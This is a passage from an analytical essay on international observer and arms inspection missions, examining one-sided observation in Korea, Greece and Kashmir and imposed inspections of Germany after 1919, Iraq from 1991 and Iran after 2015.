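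The military government invited its own observers from friendly or neighbouring states, including Russia, China, Belarus, Cambodia and Vietnam. Like the guests at Krasnoyarsk, they saw what their hosts arranged, and they had set no conditions for attending. The regional association ASEAN sent no mission, and at the end of January its chair, the Philippine foreign minister, said it had not endorsed the election. China and Russia welcomed the vote, while UN human rights officials and several Western governments rejected it.

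The excluded townships make it hard for the new parliament to claim to represent the whole country, but fuller coverage would not have made the election credible. The Korean commission at least negotiated over the electoral law and delayed its final decision until it had seen the campaign. A favourable report from observers who could have refused to give one is better evidence than the attendance of guests, even if the guests see more of the country.

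### Did going ahead harden the division?

Most of the commission thought so in 1948. They had said in February that a separate southern government would not help unite Korea, and the minority in the Interim Committee had predicted that the north would form its own. Four months after the southern vote, Korea had two governments, each claiming the whole peninsula, and in June 1950 the northern one invaded the south.

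Kim Koo and Kim Kiusic wanted talks between the zones, so they boycotted the election of a national assembly without the north. The assembly was supposed to reach out to absent groups, but it therefore lacked the southerners most interested in doing so. The Interim Committee had expressed its hopes for such talks in a covering letter, but the vote did not oblige Rhee to act on it. He could instead present his government as a complete national government with UN backing and leave the north to fill the assembly's empty seats.

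Defenders of the southern election can answer that the division was already well advanced. Before any southerner voted, the north had a central administration, had founded its own army in February 1948 and had published a draft constitution. It held its own election in August, after the southern one, but these preparations make it doubtful that this was simply a reply. A special session of the Assembly would have met the same Soviet refusal, and delay would have left two thirds of Koreans under a foreign military government with no end in sight. The succeeding UN commission's report, *Covering the Period from December 15, 1949 to September 4, 1950*, says that the exclusion of observers from the north consolidated the division and led to elections in the south alone. The commission was defending its predecessor's choice, although it is fair to say that the exclusion came first.

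Germany offers weak support for this view. It stayed divided for decades without any UN certificate for one half, but two German governments already existed when the commission was appointed.

The southern election probably did not cause the division, but it made it harder to undo. Before August 1948 the two occupying powers could in principle still have merged their zones by agreement. Afterwards a merger would have required at least one Korean government, with an army and a claim to the whole country, to give up power. Turning a regional assembly into a national government created this obstacle, and the commission could have observed an election without accepting that step. Menon's limited alternative, or the southern advisory body that one member proposed, would have produced much the same evidence about southern opinion while committing everybody to less. The Interim Committee dismissed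 a purely consultative election as contrary to the Assembly's resolution, although it read the same resolution loosely on territory. The limited version might not have lasted, because Rhee wanted a government quickly and the Americans wanted to leave.

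## Observers admitted on only one side of a border

Observers admitted on only one side of a border can find some evidence of what the government on the other side does to its neighbour, such as shell craters or the tracks of guerrillas who crossed at night. By contrast, the UN commission that was kept out of northern Korea in 1948 could learn nothing about how people voted there. Observers on one side of a border can watch it, examine damage, question villagers and prisoners, take complaints from the government that let them in, and report to a parent body such as the Security Council. They cannot visit the depots and camps on the other side, and they usually hear only one government's account.

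### How a closed side distorts the record

The number of violations on record depends on how many each side commits and on the chance that observers detect each one. Suppose two neighbouring armies each smuggle in 100 banned guns, but only one side admits observers. If the observers find half of the host's guns and one in twenty of its neighbour's, they will record 50 violations by the host and 5 by the neighbour, so the host will look ten times worse because it admitted observers.

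With shellfire, the bias can run the other way. The host will gladly show observers the craters on its own soil, but its gunners have no reason to report their own fire. In an invented example, each side fires 100 shells and the observers confirm 60 incoming and 20 outgoing, so the closed side looks three times as aggressive. The direction of the bias depends on the kind of violation and on who supplies the evidence. To correct the totals, the observers would need to know what share of each side's shells they detect, which they can't measure from one side.

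The bias affects individual sightings much less. If an observer sees a machine gun fire from across a marked frontier, the gun fired, even if the other side admitted no observers. The bias matters when someone uses the record to decide which side broke the rules more often, or treats a side with no recorded violations as innocent.

### Greece's northern frontier

In December 1946 the Greek government complained to the Security Council that Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia were supporting the communist guerrillas it was fighting. The Council sent a commission that worked in all four countries, and most of its members found the complaint justified. United Nations University's *United Nations Special Committee on the Balkans (1947-1952)* (2024) explains that the Council could not agree on what to do next, partly because of Soviet vetoes. The Council passed the matter to the General Assembly,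 which on 21 October 1947 called on the three neighbours to stop helping the guerrillas. The Assembly also created the Special Committee on the Balkans to help the four governments restore normal relations and to observe whether they followed the Assembly's recommendations.

The committee's first report, published that summer, describes repeated attempts to enter the three northern countries (United Nations, 1948). Only Greece, on the other side of the border, cooperated. Yugoslavia considered the committee an infringement of its sovereignty, Albania called it "illegal and non-existent", and Bulgaria refused to admit it for investigations. Poland and the Soviet Union never took the seats the Assembly had kept for them.

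By the end of May 1948 the committee had five observation groups on the Greek side of nearly 800 kilometres of frontier. The planned strength of four observers per group meant one observer for every 40 kilometres. Guerrillas and mines kept them out of much of the area, but they still saw a good deal. On 11 February they watched eight guerrillas cross from Yugoslavia in sight of two Yugoslav sentries. On 1 March they saw a heavy machine gun firing into Greece for about five hours from some 30 metres inside Yugoslavia, and fixed its position against the white pyramids that marked the frontier. Radio direction-finding traced the guerrillas' broadcasting station to near Belgrade.

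Evidence about events deeper inside the three countries was weaker. The Greek authorities had presented most of the roughly 500 witnesses the groups questioned, and a Greek officer was usually in the room during questioning. Most first-hand testimony about supplies came from guerrillas in Greek custody, who had reason to please their captors. The committee also argued that guerrillas in the mountains could not have carried all the shells and mines they used, so Albania must have been supplying them.

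Albania sent the UN more than a hundred complaints against Greece between January and mid-April 1948. In January the committee offered to examine the first of these, with or without Albania's help. When Albania would not cooperate, the committee questioned whether the complaints had any basis. Albania's refusal was poor evidence that they were baseless, since it rejected the committee altogether. The observers could have made at least some checks from the Greek side, as the committee had proposed, but until June the committee passed such complaints to them for information only. It still reported finding no evidence that Greece had violated the Albanian frontier.

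The one time both sides helped, the finding went against the host. In April 1948 Bulgaria accused Greek troops of firing on and abducting three of its soldiers on an island in the Evros river, where the boundary was in dispute. Greek officials gave two inconsistent accounts. Bulgarian officers agreed to meet the observers there, together with a Greek officer, and the observers concluded that the Bulgarian version was far more probable. Bulgaria may have cooperated because it expected to win this case, so it does not show that Greece was usually lying. It does show how much a second account could change a finding. (In May observers also saw Greek soldiers cross into Bulgaria to carry off guerrilla equipment, so the committee did not ignore everything its host did.)

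Australia abstained on the chapter of the report that set out the evidence. It objected to basing firm conclusions on the presumptions of observers who could enter only one of the four countries, or on witnesses whom only one government had produced. It also thought the committee had moved from conciliation to investigation. The objection did not apply to what the observers had seen for themselves, and the main conclusion was right, because all three neighbours did help the guerrillas. But readers in 1948 could not have learned from the report how much Greece had done in return.

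The Assembly accepted the committee's findings and kept it going, while the Soviet Union dismissed its witnesses as untrustworthy. New Zealand's delegate believed the observers had curbed interference from across the border. One witness had testified that guerrillas had orders not to cross into Albania when UN observers were nearby, which suggests that observation at least moved some crossings elsewhere. But aid to the guerrillas continued on a large scale through 1948. It shrank because Yugoslavia, after quarrelling with Moscow, closed its frontier to them in July 1949.

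The Greek army had defeated the guerrillas by that autumn. Some had withdrawn across the frontier, and the committee pointed out in its 1950 report to the United Nations that no international agency had verified that they were disarmed. According to the United Nations record of the 1951 debate, the Czechoslovak delegate remarked that the Assembly was taking up the Greek question for the fifth time. The Assembly dissolved the committee that December and provided for a smaller Balkan sub-commission to replace it.

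### Port inspectors in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, though they could replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance, with "neutral" meaning only that a country had sent no combat forces to the war. The UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for the south, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

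Inspection teams were stationed at five ports of entry on each side, and mobile teams were available to investigate elsewhere. Each team had equal numbers of members from the two pairs of countries, so a team could deadlock over what to inspect and what it had found.

The inspections were formally mutual, but the UN Command complained that in practice they applied mostly to the south. American supplies came in by sea through large ports, where inspectors could count them. The north had land borders with China and the Soviet Union, and the Americans accused it of bringing in combat aircraft by routes the inspection teams never saw, while Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked attempts to investigate. This bias worked against the more open side, as in the example of the guns. The complaint also suited the United States, which wanted to replace its ageing weapons in Korea with newer types that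 the armistice did not allow.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the south. The teams there left the ports in June, and the teams in the north left too. A year later the UN Command declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. The commission stayed at Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone between the two armies, but almost nothing remained of its original task.

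The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea had members on both sides of the line until the 1990s. After Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor and made the delegation leave. It expelled the Polish delegation in 1995. Poland remains a member, and according to the Swedish Armed Forces it sends two officers for short periods about twice a year, now through South Korea. Sweden and Switzerland each keep five officers at Panmunjom. In 1953, the four countries had about 400 people on the commission.

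These officers now inspect only the side that admits them. The Swiss Armed Forces say their tasks include checking guard posts, weapon positions, military exercises in the south and suspected ceasefire violations. They began observing the large American–South Korean exercises in 2005 at the request of the UN commander, General Leon LaPorte, because North Korea was criticising the exercises as aggressive. Theolin, a delegate, told Stars and Stripes (2007) that the Swedes and Swiss would spend most of their resources on verifying the UN Command's compliance with the armistice. More recently they have turned some of their attention to the disputed sea boundary in the west. Herman (2011), in *Korean War Relic Steadfastly Monitors 58-Year Truce*, connects this with Sweden's choice of a former navy chief to lead its delegation.

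The observers can check whether an exercise matches what the UN Command told them about it. It is harder for them to judge whether the exercise is defensive, because troops practising a counter-attack look much like troops practising an attack. North Korea, which might have found the reports reassuring, has had no dealings with the commission since the 1990s. Reuters' *Cow bells in the DMZ* describes how the commission's members still meet every week in a hut that straddles the border.

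### Kashmir after 1972

UN observers arrived in Kashmir on 24 January 1949 to supervise a ceasefire between India and Pakistan, and became the UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP). That July, the two countries agreed on a ceasefire line for them to monitor. For more than two decades the observers took complaints from both armies, and during the 1971 crisis they reported violations on both sides. According to UN Peacekeeping, their task since the ceasefire that ended that year's war has been to observe how strictly the two sides keep it and to report to the Secretary-General.

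In the Simla agreement of 1972, India and Pakistan replaced the old line with a slightly different Line of Control and promised to settle their disputes between themselves. India has since held that the agreement made the observers obsolete, as Greater Kashmir explains. Pakistan disagrees, and told the Security Council in January 2013 that no bilateral agreement had affected the observer group's role, as Dawn reported. The Secretary-General maintains that only the Security Council can end the mission. India has filed no complaints since 1972 and does not let the observers monitor the line from its side, although they still move their headquarters to Srinagar, in Indian-administered Kashmir, every summer.

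Pakistan still files complaints with the UN observer group and India almost never does, so the group's record of alleged violations consists almost entirely of accusations against India, whatever the two armies do. Kashmir Reader's *UN observers did not receive any reports on recent ceasefire violations* reports that after India publicly accused Pakistani soldiers of attacking one of its patrols, a UN spokesman said the observers had received no report of it from the Indian authorities. India gives up the chance to put its case on record because, by filing a complaint, it would concede that the group still has a role.

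The observers do not depend entirely on complaints. In January 2013 the UN announced that they would investigate alleged incidents although neither army had complained. Dawn's *UN urges India, Pakistan to exercise restraint as tensions mount* describes another occasion, when the observers reported a rise in military activity along the line and the UN appealed to both sides for restraint. The observers thus give the Secretary-General his own source of information, though they see one side of the line much better than the other.

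The UN observer mission, UNMOGIP, made little visible difference in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 6 May UNMOGIP (2025) published a statement by Secretary-General António Guterres, who called tensions the highest in years and urged both governments to avoid a military confrontation. India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir the next day, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 10 May.

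The observers could not have investigated the original attack without India's consent. The UN does not seem to have published any findings from them on the fighting that followed, including the heavy shelling along the line they were assigned to monitor. The armies' operations chiefs arranged the ceasefire by telephone, after diplomacy that the United States claimed to have led.

The mission continued afterwards. In October its chief, the Mexican general Ramón Guardado Sánchez, briefed foreign diplomats and defence attachés in New Delhi (UNMOGIP, *Maj Gen Guardado Sánchez briefing P5 + TCC Defense Attachés and Diplomats*, 2025). UNMOGIP's *Facts and Figures* lists 44 military observers, 75 civilian staff and a 2025 budget of about $10.1 million.

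### Why two of the missions are still there

The Korean commission no longer checks the arms limits it was created for, and the Kashmir group no longer supervises a ceasefire with access to both armies. Both have still outlasted the Balkans committee, which ended after about four years. All three had a host that wanted them and a neighbour that did not, so this does not explain why the Balkans committee ended sooner.

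| Mission | Side that admits observers | What they mainly record | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balkans committee | Greece | Aid to guerrillas from across the border | 1947–51 |
| Neutral Nations commission | Both until the 1990s, then the south | Conduct of the UN Command | Since 1953 |
| Kashmir observer group | Both until 1972, then mainly Pakistan | Complaints from Pakistan, activity near the line | Since 1949 |

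Low cost explains less than one might expect. The Balkans committee received $610,162 for the first ten months of 1948, according to a supplementary United Nations report. That is roughly $10 million a year in today's prices, close to what the Kashmir group costs now. The figure excludes the observers' pay and equipment, which their own governments covered. Low cost may still be necessary for a mission to last. The Korean commission has survived at a fortieth of its original size, and it's hard to imagine Sweden and Switzerland paying for hundreds of officers to do its present work.

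The missions' opponents do not seem to care much about the money either. India pays about 1 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so the Kashmir group costs it around $100,000 a year. According to Aaj English TV's *UN approves budget for it's Military Observer Mission in India & Pakistan*, India has nevertheless tried to cut the group's funding and abolish a vacant post in Srinagar, but the General Assembly refused. The outlet is Pakistani and presents this as a diplomatic victory. Still, a fight over one vacant post makes sense only if India objects to the group's existence rather than its cost.

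The observer mission in Kashmir is useful to Pakistan. India treats Kashmir as an integral part of its territory, while Pakistan insists that it is an international dispute, a position it repeated at the UN in June 2026 (The News, 2026). The presence of foreign officers along the line supports Pakistan's argument even if they find nothing. In Korea, the UN Command gets outside witnesses who can answer charges that its exercises break the armistice. Greece also benefited from its observers, but much less once the guerrillas had lost. The host benefited in all three cases, but this does not explain why governments with no stake in the dispute go along with the arrangement.

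They go along partly because closing a mission would mean taking sides. The Security Council would have to vote to end the Kashmir group, and that would look like endorsing India's reading of the Simla agreement. China, which is close to Pakistan, could veto it. The Korean commission is part of the armistice, which the two sides can amend only by agreement, and closing it would support North Korea's claim that the armistice machinery is defunct. The Balkans committee was also meant to continue until the Assembly decided otherwise, but the Assembly debated Greece every year and could declare the committee's work done without conceding anything to Albania or Bulgaria.

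That declaration was possible because the war in Greece had ended, whereas the disputes over Korea and Kashmir continue. Three cases are too few to tell whether missions stay open because closing them is politically difficult or because the conflict is unsettled. The two reasons are also connected, since closing the Kashmir group would be politically easy if India and Pakistan had agreed on a border.

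## Agreements under which only one side is inspected

Albania and India could refuse observers without serious consequences, but a government that has just lost a war or needs sanctions lifted may face much worse consequences for refusing. Germany after the First World War, Iraq from 1991 and Iran under its 2015 nuclear deal all admitted inspectors, while the governments that had demanded the inspections accepted none in return.

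### Why a government submits

Inspectors usually get the widest rights after one side has lost a war, because the loser has little say in the terms. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, points out that victors may want such an arrangement when a war ends before they have destroyed the loser's military, as in 1918 and 1991. The defeated government signs to avoid more fighting, but many of its officers and officials then obstruct the inspections however they can. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the inspectors' right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time came from the end of a war and is unlikely to be a model for later inspections.

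Sanctions give a government a reason to want a clean inspection report, but not necessarily a reason to be candid. A government that gives access in exchange for concessions will usually give only the access it agreed to, and may stop when the concessions stop. In practice these pressures overlap, as they did in Iraq, which was both defeated and under sanctions.

In each case, the government compares what will happen if it refuses with what will happen if it cooperates. Let L be its loss from a penalty, such as an invasion or continued sanctions. Let a be the chance of suffering the penalty after refusing, and b the chance of suffering it despite cooperating. If inspections cost the government C, in exposed secrets and wounded pride, cooperation pays when

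(a − b)L > C

With L = 20 and C = 4, the difference between a and b has to exceed 0.2. A government that expects the penalty nine times in ten if it refuses, and three times in ten if it cooperates, has good reason to admit inspectors. If it expects the penalty eight times in ten even when it cooperates, the difference falls to 0.1 and it does better to refuse, although the penalty is as heavy as before. (The numbers are invented.)

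### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. The articles reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let Allied officers go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Germany had to give them any document they thought necessary and pay for their upkeep. France wanted this control to be permanent, but Britain and the United States did not. The three countries settled on inspections that would end once Germany had disarmed, after which the League of Nations could order an investigation by majority vote.

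Separate commissions covered the army, the navy and aviation. Tanner reports that the military commission carried out 33,381 inspections in 39½ months of active work, or about 845 a month. He gives two staff counts, one of about 400 officers with 1,000 supporting personnel and one of a little over 1,000 people in all. According to the State Department's figures, the three commissions together cost 28.8 million gold marks. Time's *Momentous Transition* gave $15 million, more than twice as much.

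By the spring of 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aeroplanes. Nobody could say what share of the total this was. The treaty had come into force late, and the German army had demobilised without Allied control, so the commission never had a reliable starting count. The treaty also did not define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether a sporting rifle counted.

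Many Germans hated the commission as a reminder of defeat, and it closed arms factories while returning soldiers were looking for work. Crowds stoned officers' cars in Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1924. Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns in a single plant in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they exposed, with money the German government had to advance. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe because that would be about one for every three Germans.

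Threats secured German compliance for a time. In May 1921 the Allies issued an ultimatum, threatening to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany complied. Germany accepted, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the terms. But in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German government responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years.

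After the crisis the Allies carried out a general inspection, with more than 2,000 visits in five months. They found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The other 5 per cent included military training for irregular forces and a general staff that was supposed to have disbanded. The Allies considered these violations serious enough to delay withdrawing troops from part of the Rhineland.

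The commission could go anywhere in Germany, so the army took some of its most important work abroad. It arranged with the Soviet Union to test tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and aircraft at Lipetsk. German companies also had weapons built or tested in other countries. The Allies had heard of the Soviet connection early on but had no hard evidence until December 1926, when the Manchester Guardian published details leaked by German Social Democrats.

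Days after the disclosure, the Allies still agreed to withdraw the commission, and the last inspectors left on 31 January 1927. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League in 1926, and a British member of the commission believed that the Allies ended inspections in return for Locarno. The League never used its right to investigate. The commission's final report went into the League's archives. In November 1933, with Hitler in power, the British government was still telling Parliament that publication was a matter for the League (Hansard (1933)). Days later a Belgian senator had parts of the report published. A newspaper account, *Germany's Obligations*, lists hidden arms, militarised police and military training for young people.

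Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the secretly trained troops, who lacked heavy weapons and, even fully mobilised, would have been outnumbered by France's active forces. He takes the secret research and testing more seriously, because it kept German designers up to date. The commission therefore dealt well with existing weapons but did badly at stopping Germany from maintaining the knowledge needed to build new ones. It had also found enough to report that Germany was cheating, so better inspectors would not have changed the decision to leave.

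### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 of April 1991 banned Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Under the resolution, the embargo on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq had disarmed. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), inspectors had the right to arrive without notice at declared and undeclared sites, interview staff, copy records, take aerial photographs and remove samples from the country. UNSCOM handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

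Iraq was liable for the whole cost of UNSCOM's work, but the money did not arrive reliably until late 1996, when the UN began taking 0.8 per cent of the proceeds from Iraqi oil sales it supervised. Before that, UNSCOM used frozen Iraqi assets and relied on other governments for money, aircraft and specialists.

Iraq's first declarations left out two thirds of its operational long-range missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological ones. It later said that it had secretly destroyed these in the summer of 1991. The secret destruction violated the resolution, which required Iraq to disarm under supervision. Iraq also could not prove that it had disarmed, because nobody from outside had watched and the records were poor.

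Inspectors uncovered the biological programme largely by accounting for imported materials. They learned from suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and gave inspectors over half a million pages of documents. The following year UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that Iraq had passed off as an animal-feed factory.

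Iraq's account of its work on the nerve agent VX changed in much the same way. It declared only laboratory research in 1991, but in 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of much more, it admitted to having made 3.9 tonnes (*Examples of lessons learned* (2005)). In both cases, inspectors had free access to buildings for years before they had a true account of what had happened inside.

UNSCOM still destroyed a great deal, including about 38,500 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. It also accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq bought from the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone, although important questions remained.

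In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. *Regime Strategic Intent*, from the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, says that Saddam Hussein had expected sanctions relief once he believed he had complied, but had given up on it by 1998. Sanctions also hurt him less by then, because he was selling oil under the UN's humanitarian programme and smuggling more outside it. His illicit income eventually came to about $11 billion. Iraq stopped cooperating with the UN inspectors, UNSCOM, in October 1998. They withdrew in December, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let them return.

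UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade and the Security Council had warned of "serious consequences". UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. It also began destroying Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles because they could fly further than 150 kilometres. The IAEA reported no sign that the nuclear weapons programme had restarted. But UNMOVIC's May 2003 report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, said that the long list of unresolved issues had not become shorter. Many of those issues concerned weapons that Iraq had destroyed in 1991 and could not account for. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

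The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Iraq had probably kept no Scuds. Arms Control Today summarises the group's conclusion that Saddam had not restarted his nuclear, chemical or biological programmes but wanted to be able to restart them once sanctions ended. The evidence for that intention is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone, because there was no written plan and the group relied heavily on interviews with detained officials who feared prosecution.

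Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, judges that UNMOVIC was closer to the truth than American intelligence, and suggests that the presence of inspectors helped persuade Saddam to disarm. The timing fits, since Iraq began secretly destroying weapons soon after they arrived. UNMOVIC also claims that its predecessor's monitoring essentially ensured that Iraq revived no banned programme while inspectors were present. But Iraq did not revive its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes in the four years without inspectors either, which suggests that sanctions were much of the reason. Iraq was allowed to build short-range missiles, however, so it kept its missile engineers and factories, and after 1998 it sped up development and drew up designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres.

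### Iran and the 2015 deal

As a member of the NPT, Iran already had to give the IAEA access to its declared nuclear material. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its enrichment and accept more monitoring. Iran would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium for ten years, and for fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. It also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, monitoring of centrifuge production for 20 years and monitoring of uranium from its mines for 25.

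In return, the UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and the United States stopped punishing foreign companies for buying Iranian oil. Iran also regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad. People in Tehran celebrated when the deal was announced, although Iranian conservatives called it a surrender.

The deal also covered disputes over access to undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request. If they failed, a commission of the eight signatories had 7 days to decide by five votes, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. American critics thought 24 days would be enough to remove equipment, though traces of uranium are hard to clean up. The United States, its three European allies and the European Union together had five votes, so they could outvote Iran even if Russia and China took its side.

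They lost that majority in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran continued to keep to them for another year. From July 2019 it exceeded one limit after another but allowed inspectors to measure each breach. This made sense as a bargaining tactic, because Iran wanted European governments to compensate it for the lost trade, and a breach that the IAEA had measured put more pressure on them than an Iranian announcement would have.

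Iran first cut access substantially in February 2021, under a law its parliament passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and kept the recordings from some IAEA cameras, promising to hand them over if sanctions were lifted. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, after the IAEA's board criticised it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran was making.

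Those visits produced the last reliable figure for Iran's most sensitive material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is roughly enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure, though Iran would probably enrich the uranium further before making them.

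On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The inspectors never made the visit and still do not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors in July 2025. Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the Security Council resolution behind the deal that let any participant bring back UN sanctions. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop them with a veto. They took effect again at the end of September, though Russia and China reject their legality. Meanwhile, inspectors regained some access to sites the strikes had not hit (Qazinform's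 *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but a second war began on 28 February 2026.

By November 2026, inspectors in Iran could visit only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September, the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that Iran had shown good faith by allowing every planned inspection at Bushehr in 2026, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported. Those inspections are weak evidence of good faith because the missing uranium was never at Bushehr.

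Iran's refusal to allow inspections elsewhere is not good evidence of a bomb programme either. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the government's argument that nobody can expect normal safeguards while attacks continue. Even a government with no plans for a bomb would hesitate to reveal where its uranium was while two enemies were threatening to destroy it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said there was no sign that Iran was rebuilding them. Satellites can help check for construction but are much less useful for finding uranium that would fit in a few dozen portable cylinders.

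### Did cooperation last only while the reward or threat did?

| Country | What it hoped to gain or avoid | When access improved | When access shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Avoid occupation of the Ruhr; see Allied troops leave | 1921, after an ultimatum | 1923, after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr |
| Iraq | End sanctions; in 2002, avoid invasion | 1991 and 2002 | 1998, after it gave up on sanctions relief |
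| Iran | End sanctions | 2016 | 2021, and again after the 2025 strikes |

The size of the reward or threat explains less about whether an inspected government cooperated than whether it thought cooperation would make a difference. In the model, this is the gap between a and b. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over reparations, so Germany could not have prevented the occupation by disarming faster. Albright told Iraq in her speech that disarmament might not end sanctions. Iran lost most of its reward in 2018 while it was complying, and inspectors were still working there when Israel attacked in 2025.

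Iran's record between 2018 and 2021 is the best evidence that a country can keep accepting inspections after losing most of the reward for them. Iran allowed the nuclear deal's extra inspections for almost three years after the United States withdrew. This helped protect its remaining benefits, which were much smaller than the original reward. UN sanctions remained lifted, a UN arms embargo was due to expire in October 2020, and a new American president might have rejoined the deal.

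Threats of force improved inspectors' access in 1921 and 2002. Actual force was followed by less access in Germany in 1923 and in Iran in 2025, perhaps because it used up the threat and gave the host new secrets to protect. Iraq in 1998 is a less clear case because it had stopped cooperating before the bombing. In 2003, force produced complete access in Iraq, but only by removing the government.

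In Germany, the inspecting side gave up first. Britain wanted reconciliation, and France could no longer insist without Britain's agreement, because in 1923 the Allies had changed the commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity. An inspected government can wait if it expects its opponents to tire or quarrel, and German officials had been counting on this since 1920.

### The charge of discrimination

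Germany, Iraq and Iran all complained that their accusers kept weapons that they themselves were forbidden to have. In 1919 the German delegation asked the other powers to reduce their own armaments and abolish conscription within two years, and the Allies refused to negotiate. Yet the introduction to the treaty's military clauses said that German disarmament would make possible "a general limitation of armaments of all nations". Resolution 687 similarly presents Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Neither goal was achieved. Iraq and Iran could point to Israel, which has never joined the NPT and which most experts believe has nuclear weapons.

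The usual defence of one-sided inspection is that the inspected state's own conduct justified it. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and run a secret nuclear programme while a member of the NPT. Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. This defence is much weaker for Germany after the First World War, since Germany had broken no earlier disarmament treaty and rejected the Allies' claim that it alone was responsible for the war.

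Iran's opponents could also justify inspecting only Iran by pointing out that it had received sanctions relief in return. That was a good argument in 2016, but the United States could hardly use it to demand the deal's extra inspections after leaving the deal and reimposing sanctions in 2018. It could still demand ordinary safeguards, because Iran must accept those under the NPT whether or not sanctions are lifted.

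Tanner argues that the humiliation of seeing foreign officers inspect at will eventually outweighed any security the Allies had gained. The effect of that humiliation is hard to separate from the effects of reparations, lost territory and the Depression. In 1933 General Wilhelm Groener, a former German defence minister, went further and blamed the limits on the army for driving young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

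An earlier breach may justify inspecting one state more closely than others, but it does not determine how long the closer inspections should last. Under the Iran nuclear deal, the main limits and extra inspections were to lapse in stages between 2025 and 2040, and the other signatories promised eventually to treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. Many American opponents of the deal considered these expiry dates its worst feature.

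## Treaties that work without some of the states that matter

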